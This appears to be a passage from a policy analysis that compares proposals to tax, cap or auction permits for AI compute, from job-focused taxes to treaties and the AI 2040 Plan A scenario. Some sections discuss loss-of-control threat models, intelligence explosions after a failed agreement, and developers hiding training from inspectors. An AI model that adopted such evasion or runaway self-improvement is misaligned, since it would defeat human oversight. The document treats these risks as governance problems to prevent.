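The European carbon market needed verified data for each plant before its cap had much effect, and a compute quota would need the same for each developer. Free permits and first-come licences give the scarcity rent to established companies, whatever the permits are for. Leakage is likely to be worse for compute than for carbon. Singapore's limit had little influence over construction in Johor, and Chinese companies rented chips that they were not allowed to buy. As with the H200 sales, a foreign government with its own plans for AI can also change the quantity sold far more than the tax or the limit does, which is rare in carbon markets.

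The main difference between carbon and compute limits is how much harm a mistake does. If companies emit 11 million tons of carbon dioxide in one year and 7 million in the next, the atmosphere ends up with almost the same amount as if they had emitted 9 million in each. The regulator can therefore correct a loose cap by issuing fewer permits later. If a catastrophe occurs once annual compute use passes 9 units, using 11 units and then 7 causes it in the first year, even though the average is 9. The EU introduced a lasting remedy for surplus permits 14 years after its carbon market opened, and the delay was tolerable because no single year's emissions were decisive.

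## Proposals to tax compute, cap it or do both

The current proposals for compute taxes and caps have no track record, so they can be judged only by their reasoning. They differ in what they regulate and how strictly, and most of all in the harm they are meant to prevent.

### The 2026 debate over a compute tax

In 2026 the economist Anton Korinek told the Wall Street Journal that the compute tax had gone from select circles to the mainstream in about three months. Most arguments for it still concern jobs and public revenue. Legal 500's *Why AI Demands A New Tax Conversation* (2026), for example, starts from Social Security, whose retirement fund may run out by 2032. Ramzanali lists 34 taxes, but only the 12 on data centres and chips would clearly raise the cost of a training run. The others include taxes on robotaxis and surveillance advertising.

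*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys compute taxes, token taxes and state-issued compute permits as ways to share income. Its conclusions assume that AI does what people want, so they don't cover loss of control.

The economists in the Journal's article disagree mainly about jobs and money. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026) quotes most of them. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate, calls the tax a sensible way to slow automation. Korinek expects it to raise only a little money, and he and Lee Lockwood liken it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They are more sympathetic to a tax on the flow of AI services than to one on the stock of chips and data centres. Pascual Restrepo objects to raising the cost of everything that depends on computing. Erik Brynjolfsson points out that a company with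 1,000 workers pays more tax than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines, and Albrecht would correct that imbalance before creating a new tax. The correction might save jobs, but it would give a frontier developer no reason to make its next training run smaller.

The politicians' plans also concern income. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, wants to tax AI agents instead of human labour, according to Al Jazeera's Arabic summary of New York Times reporting. Senator Elizabeth Warren has suggested an excise tax on the energy that data centres use. *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* (Bramwell, 2026) describes this as one of several plans to spread the wealth of the AI boom. Data-centre operators would pay the tax, and utilities already meter their electricity.

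An energy tax of ordinary size would hardly slow frontier training. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites a proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin to charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to reduce emissions. If an H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the tax adds about 7 cents to the $2 price of renting one for an hour. If demand for compute has a price elasticity of 1 and training compute grows fivefold a year, the resulting delay is about eight days. The charge per operation would also fall each year as chips became more efficient.

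### Albrecht's argument when the danger is real

Albrecht's case rests on two standard results about taxation. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that governments should tax what people consume rather than the inputs companies use, because taxing inputs distorts production. Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd argued against taxing capital, which includes data centres. Albrecht adds that workers bear the burden of a tax on mobile capital through lower wages.

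Both results concern taxes for raising revenue, so they don't show that a dangerous input should go untaxed when its price leaves out the danger. Albrecht writes that the harm from a tax grows with the square of its rate, which is true if the tax only stops useful activity. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that each extra dollar of tax cuts compute by a billion chip-hours. A $5 tax then costs developers $12.5 billion in lost value. If each chip-hour does $5 of expected harm, the tax also prevents $25 billion of harm, for a net gain of $12.5 billion. If chip-hours do no harm, the tax has no benefit to offset the developers' $12.5 billion loss.

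Albrecht considers externalities and suggests that the best tax might be negative, because chip makers learn by producing and users of a general-purpose technology make discoveries that benefit others. By his principle, the best tax is the harm to others minus the benefit to others. In an earlier example, a chip-hour did either $1 or $100 of expected harm, depending on the chance of catastrophe. If the benefits to others are worth $3 per chip-hour, the right policy is a $2 subsidy in the first case and a $97 tax in the second.

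Albrecht is wary of such calculations because people could use them to claim that AI is wonderful or that it will kill everyone. His concern about the evidence is reasonable, but setting the tax at zero also requires a guess that the benefits and harms to others are about equal. That guess is plausible for weather forecasting but much less so for frontier research, where most of the danger probably lies. Albrecht's argument, like Restrepo's objection, is therefore much stronger against a tax on all compute than against one on frontier research alone.

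Albrecht's practical objections are stronger. Legislators would have to define taxable compute. A narrow definition would encourage companies to relabel their compute, while a broad one would cover phones and video games. A high threshold per company would exempt phones but would not separate research from customer service. Albrecht also warns that a tax in the United States alone would send training runs to Canada or the Gulf states. The blogger at Bayesian Investor answers that data centres take years to move and that some users need them nearby. This answer is weaker for training than for customer service, because training can run far from customers. Developers that rent chips can also move sooner.

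The same blogger thinks that policy should soon aim more at avoiding ruin, by which he means fiscal ruin, than at increasing wealth. His temporary compute tax would cover a trillion-dollar shortfall left after a 30% value-added tax, a 2% land tax and a 35% corporate tax. The principle applies equally well to a catastrophe caused by AI, but his tax is less suited to preventing one. A temporary tax that starts after workers lose their jobs could easily come too late to prevent a loss of control, and it would end when tax revenue recovered, regardless of the danger.

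### Taxing operations or tokens

National Law Review explains that a tax on operations would fall on the company that trains and runs a model, while a token tax would be added to the customer's bill. The token tax is easier to collect, but it applies only to what a developer sells.

A token tax would miss the compute used for training, and Bornstein and Bedi's figures can be used to estimate how much that is. They estimate that a model with half a trillion parameters needs about 8 × 10^14 operations for an exchange of 750 tokens, or roughly 10^12 per token. For this model, a tax of $1 per million tokens is therefore about the same as $1 per 10^18 operations. At that rate, a training run of 10^27 operations would owe $1 billion under an operation tax and nothing under a token tax. Bornstein and Bedi also estimate that OpenAI uses about 10^27 operations a year to answer customers, so a token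 tax would cover that service but exempt a training run that used as much compute.

A fixed tax per token could also give customers less reason to choose weaker, and probably safer, models. If a small model costs 20 cents per million tokens and a powerful one costs $10, a tax of $1 per million tokens makes the small model six times as expensive but adds only 10% to the price of the powerful one. Taxing a percentage of the bill avoids this problem, though it still doesn't cover the compute used for training.

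felipecalerof objects to a flat token tax because misalignment and catastrophic misuse depend more on how capable models are than on how widely people use them. He acknowledges an indirect effect, since lower sales leave developers with less to invest in research. In a race, however, developers may borrow the money instead. For unemployment he suggests a tax on customer use that rises with a model's capability, on the assumption that stronger models replace more workers. Officials would first check whether this is happening, and would use a flat rate if job losses followed the amount of use. He is less sure of this plan than of his limits on research, because capability is hard to measure for tax purposes and companies could avoid a high tax by running open-weight models themselves.

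### A chip tax to pay for safety research

Charles Jones asks whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research, one of the few questions in the tax debate that start from the risk of catastrophe. Safety research is a natural candidate for public money because developers do too little of it. A developer that discovers how to control models better pays the whole cost, while its rivals and the public share the benefit.

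The tax rate needed to pay for safety research is far below the rate that would slow developers down. Companies are spending roughly $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026. A 1% tax would raise about $10 billion, a thousand times the maximum that Congress gave the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation for 2026. If the price elasticity of demand for compute is 1 and frontier compute grows fivefold a year, that tax would delay frontier compute by about two days. A tax that doubled the price would delay it by five months and raise around $500 billion a year, probably much more than safety researchers could spend well. A government could therefore set a low tax to fund research and use another rule to limit compute.

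If the safety research budget depended on the tax, a strict limit that reduced chip sales would also cut research funding, just when the government had decided that the danger was serious. Developers might also cut their own safety work once the public was paying for it, and outside researchers would need access to frontier models, which funding alone would not give them. An annual appropriation could fund the same research without a chip tax. The argument for the tax is that it charges the companies that create the risk, and that its revenue grows as they buy more chips.

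### Treaties that cap training runs

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil have drafted a treaty meant to prevent both loss of control of AI and human misuse of it. Its rules depend on how many operations are used to develop a model. States would prohibit the development, possession and use of any system above a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 operations. Developers using between 10^21 and 10^24 operations would have to show that they were following rules on matters such as information security and outside audits. States would have to enforce the treaty on companies and on their own armed forces.

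These levels are very low. At the speed and rental price assumed earlier for an H100, 10^24 operations cost about $1.4 million and 10^21 cost about $1,400, so even a small university project could need approval. More than 30 models had already passed 10^25 operations by mid-2025. The treaty would therefore require governments to withdraw models that millions of people use, which is much harder to agree on than a limit on larger models.

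The best defence of a low threshold is that algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today will take 10^24 in about two years. Under the draft, a yearly conference in Geneva would review the threshold, and an international agency would later have the power to change it. The agency could also lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. A yearly review may be too slow, because the states would have to agree on a deep cut each time to keep up. The draft also defines an operation as a 32-bit calculation. Developers now do most of their training with shorter numbers, so negotiators would have to change the definition to cover those calculations.

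The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a broader agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. It would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. The main weakness of a compute cap is that better algorithms let developers build more capable AI with the same amount of compute. Restricting research addresses this, but research is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

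MIRI's researchers concede that their proposed agreement has several drawbacks. People would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also see some risk that the agreement would help authoritarian governments, though less than the present course would. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence even more dangerous, so the agreement is hard to justify for anyone who thinks the danger is modest. felipecalerof, who generally opposes pauses, accepts that one could be right if harm jumps suddenly, if warning signs are poor, or if preparation takes so long that nothing else gives people enough time. The two sides disagree mostly about whether those conditions hold.

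### Auctioned permits in Plan A

In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Inspectors check that data centres are not secretly training stronger models, and companies publish their research so that they gain less by racing. Governments also limit how fast companies can add computing power and robots. They auction permits for this capacity and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend, according to Buteau's *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*.

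The permits limit growth, while the inspections and the slowdown in software protect directly against loss of control. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of a podcast on the plan, describe a limit of one doubling a year. But in the scenario, the limit in 2032 is fourfold growth, and the American cap that year is 5 billion H100-equivalents, 250 times what chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. So the scheme is far looser than a freeze on chips. Any company in the automated economy could be a buyer.

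Plan A favors making models more capable with hardware instead of new algorithms. With plenty of compute, developers can run large models that reason in readable language, which people can check. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* accepts this advantage but warns that the added compute would be dangerous if the agreement failed. By its reading of the plan's supplement, total compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year with 2030 compute would then take two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040. Developers could also start using algorithms that the agreement had forbidden.

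To deter cheating, Plan A would have each country put its data centres where the other can destroy them. Forethought doubts that this threat would work. A country that cheated could finish in days, before anyone noticed. The other country would have to destroy its own economy's computing power too, along with chip factories and robots, and might prefer to join the race. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls, and a government about to destroy most of its industry would face far greater pressure.

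Forethought would start by freezing the number of chips and letting capability grow slowly through software. Its best argument is that this choice is easier to reverse. If software progress turned out to be unsafe, governments could still allow more chips, whereas a government that had allowed too many would have to persuade owners to destroy them. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests a similar plan with tight limits on chip supply, and guesses that it could often gain 15 to 30 years. But better algorithms are easier to steal or hide than chips, and Forethought is unsure which course is safer. People also disagree about how much a faster intelligence explosion matters. If people learned to control powerful AI through ten more years of safety research, a fast explosion in 2040 might be less dangerous than a slow one in 2030.

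The dividend also gives voters a financial interest in where the cap is set. If demand for permits is inelastic, a tighter cap raises their price enough to increase revenue, so voters receive more. If demand is elastic, they receive more when the government sells more permits. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036, so many households would depend on the dividend, and governments would find it hard to ignore them when setting the cap.

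A cap on data-centre chips leaves out games consoles and home computers. If production looked likely to double, the plan would extend the permits to consumer chips or have them redesigned to be useless for training AI, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains. This partly answers Albrecht's worry about taxing every processor, since most owners would face no rule until their chips added up to a real threat. The larger doubt is political, because the scenario has the United States making only good choices, as the blogger Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

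### Permits weighted by risk

Under an ordinary permit system, a careful developer can sell its permits to a reckless one. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes to correct this with risk weights. A regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, and would cap the total compute for them in each period. Independent evaluators would then set each developer's risk weight, which is the number of permits it needs per chip-hour. A developer with strong safeguards might need half a permit, and one with weak safeguards might need two. If permits cost $1 each, the permits for a run of 10 million chip-hours would cost the first developer $5 million and the second $20 million.

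Weighting chip-hours by each developer's risk multiplier turns a cap on compute into a cap on estimated danger. Permits for 100 million units allow 200 million chip-hours if every developer has a multiplier of 0.5, and 50 million if every developer has a multiplier of 2. This is an improvement if the multipliers are accurate. If evaluators give 0.5 to a developer that deserves 2, it can create four times as much danger as the regulator intended without exceeding its permits. Evaluators would also have to set the multiplier before training, when they could test the developer's security and earlier models but not the new model.

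Christoph compares this to banking, where regulators require more capital against riskier loans, and admits that both systems have problems with measurement and gaming. He also expects developers to split their work into runs below the threshold. He argues that random audits and rising penalties would make evasion more expensive than compliance, and that imperfect pricing is better than none. The last claim is too general, because charging a single seller for the full harm can leave society worse off than charging nothing, as the earlier example showed. It is more convincing for catastrophic risk, where the harm can be much larger than the seller's margin.

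The auction revenue would pay for inspectors, evaluation centres and shared safety work, especially in countries that lack them. Unlike Plan A's dividend, this spending would support the rule, because the accuracy of the multipliers depends on the quality of the evaluations.

### Permits for efficiency

Bornstein and Bedi propose the same kind of market, but to cut emissions and help universities and small companies compete. Their permits would cover only inference, the computing that answers customers' requests, because they think a cap on all AI development would be harsh and damage research. A company above a certain size would receive free allowances of electrical power each year and could sell or save what it didn't use.

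They prove that companies would use fewer operations than without the scheme. In their model, a company that uses x operations suffers a loss of x^(−k) from imperfect answers and pays a for each operation. Its best choice is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

If the company can also sell its permit for each unused operation at a price b, a + b replaces a in the formula, so x falls. With k = 1 and b = a, the company uses 29% fewer operations. At the margin, the permit has the same effect as a tax of b per operation.

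The proof takes the company's allowance as given, but their formula for handing out allowances does not. The allowance is

O × B × C,

where O is the number of operations the company uses, B is a benchmark for power per operation, and C is an adjustment that is normally 1. A company that uses twice as many operations therefore receives twice the allowance, perhaps with a delay. If it needs half the benchmark power per operation, its allowance covers twice the operations it was using. The scheme limits the power used per operation, and companies can keep adding operations. Tightening the benchmark each year would reduce total computing only if it outpaced both the improvement in chips and the growth in use.

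The scheme has some merit for Bornstein and Bedi's own aims, since it rewards companies that waste less electricity. But it could backfire as protection against catastrophe. A developer could move chips from serving customers to research, where no allowance is required. The scheme also rewards efficiency gains that help the developer do more with fewer chips. Bornstein and Bedi suggest that more competitors would also reduce the danger of a few companies controlling advanced AI, but in Gan's simulations more competitors usually meant a faster race.

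### A rising tax below a hard cap

felipecalerof proposes three rules for each company's research compute, counted in operations over a year and including failed experiments. A tax starts above a level that exempts small developers, and its rate rises towards a hard cap on the company's total. A separate cap applies to single training runs. Developers that win approval for a safety case, a documented argument that their next models will be safe, receive a higher cap, which gives them a reason to do safety work that customers would not pay for.

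How strict these rules are would depend on the evidence. Warning signs would include dangerous abilities in tests, a rising share of compute going to AI systems that do research inside the company, and faster growth on indexes such as Epoch's. Because committees are slow, felipecalerof suggests limits that tighten automatically when a measure passes a threshold, or a schedule that applies unless officials override it. Inspectors could check a company's reported research compute by subtracting the compute used to serve customers from the total, though a dishonest company could inflate the customer figure.

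He would use a hard cap for sudden harms, because it directly controls the amount of compute, and a tax for gradual harms, because it lets the most valuable work continue.

This division doesn't fit a sudden harm whose starting point is unknown. In the earlier example with a threshold somewhere between 5 and 25 units of compute, the best quota and the best flat tax each gave $37.5 billion. A tax that is zero up to 5 units and $5 per chip-hour above that gives $38.5 billion, because developers use 5 units when demand is low and 7 when it is high. A tax that starts above a set amount of compute is therefore useful against sudden harm too, and felipecalerof's own design includes one.

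His second argument for the cap holds despite this uncertainty. Since nobody knows where dangerous capabilities begin, he wants to limit how fast capability grows, so that tests can catch a dangerous ability as it appears. If tests take three months to reveal one, developers moving at the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index would go 3.5 points past the level where danger begins before anyone knew. At half that pace they would go 1.75 points past it, wherever that level is. A tax could not guarantee the slower pace, because developers would speed up if demand surged. Koh and Sanguanmoo's moving speed limit relies on a similar idea. The argument fails if tests can't detect the danger, or if the first dangerous model does its damage before the tests are complete. It also assumes that research compute determines the pace of progress, which the available measurements support only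 indirectly.

The most serious objection to the plan is foreign competition, because a limit on American companies might let Chinese ones catch up. felipecalerof replies that governments may become more willing to sign an agreement, or that the American lead may grow large enough to allow a slowdown. Neither has happened yet, so he describes the rules as preparation for a danger that may not arrive. He admits that preparing now is also disputed. A weak version would be easier to pass now and could be strengthened later, but a government with the power to slow AI may use it when another tool would be better.

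### The proposals side by side

The table does not show who must pay or comply. This is usually the developer or data-centre operator under a tax, and the state under a treaty.

| Proposal | Unit regulated | Instrument | Harm targeted | How the level changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson's compute tax | Computing power | Tax | Job losses | New legislation |
| Korinek and Lockwood's token tax | Tokens sold | Tax | Lost tax revenue | New legislation |
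| Yang's tax | AI agents | Tax | Job losses | New legislation |
| Warren's tax | Electricity used by data centres | Tax | Unequal sharing of AI's gains | New legislation |
| Jones's question | GPUs | Tax that funds safety research | Catastrophe | Left open |
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Operations per model | Cap | Loss of control and misuse | Yearly conference, later an agency |
| MIRI's agreement | Training runs, chips and research | Caps and bans | Superintelligence that people can't control | Stays until safe development is possible |
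| AI Futures Project's Plan A | New chips and robots | Auctioned permits, alongside a software slowdown | Growth too fast to manage; loss of control | Agreed growth rate |
| Forethought's alternative | Chips and chip factories | Cap | A sudden explosion if an agreement fails | Loosened if software progress proves less safe |
| Christoph's permits | Training compute, weighted by risk | Auctioned, tradable permits | Misuse and weak safeguards | Cap for each period; multipliers from evaluations |
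| Bornstein and Bedi's permits | Power used to serve customers | Free, tradable permits | Emissions and concentration | Efficiency benchmark |
| felipecalerof's research limits | Yearly research operations and single runs | Rising tax below a hard cap, plus a cap per run | Catastrophe (caps); gradual social harm (tax) | Automatic triggers or a set schedule; safety cases |
| felipecalerof's tax on customer use | Use of the most capable models | Tax that rises with capability | Job losses | Observed effect on employment |
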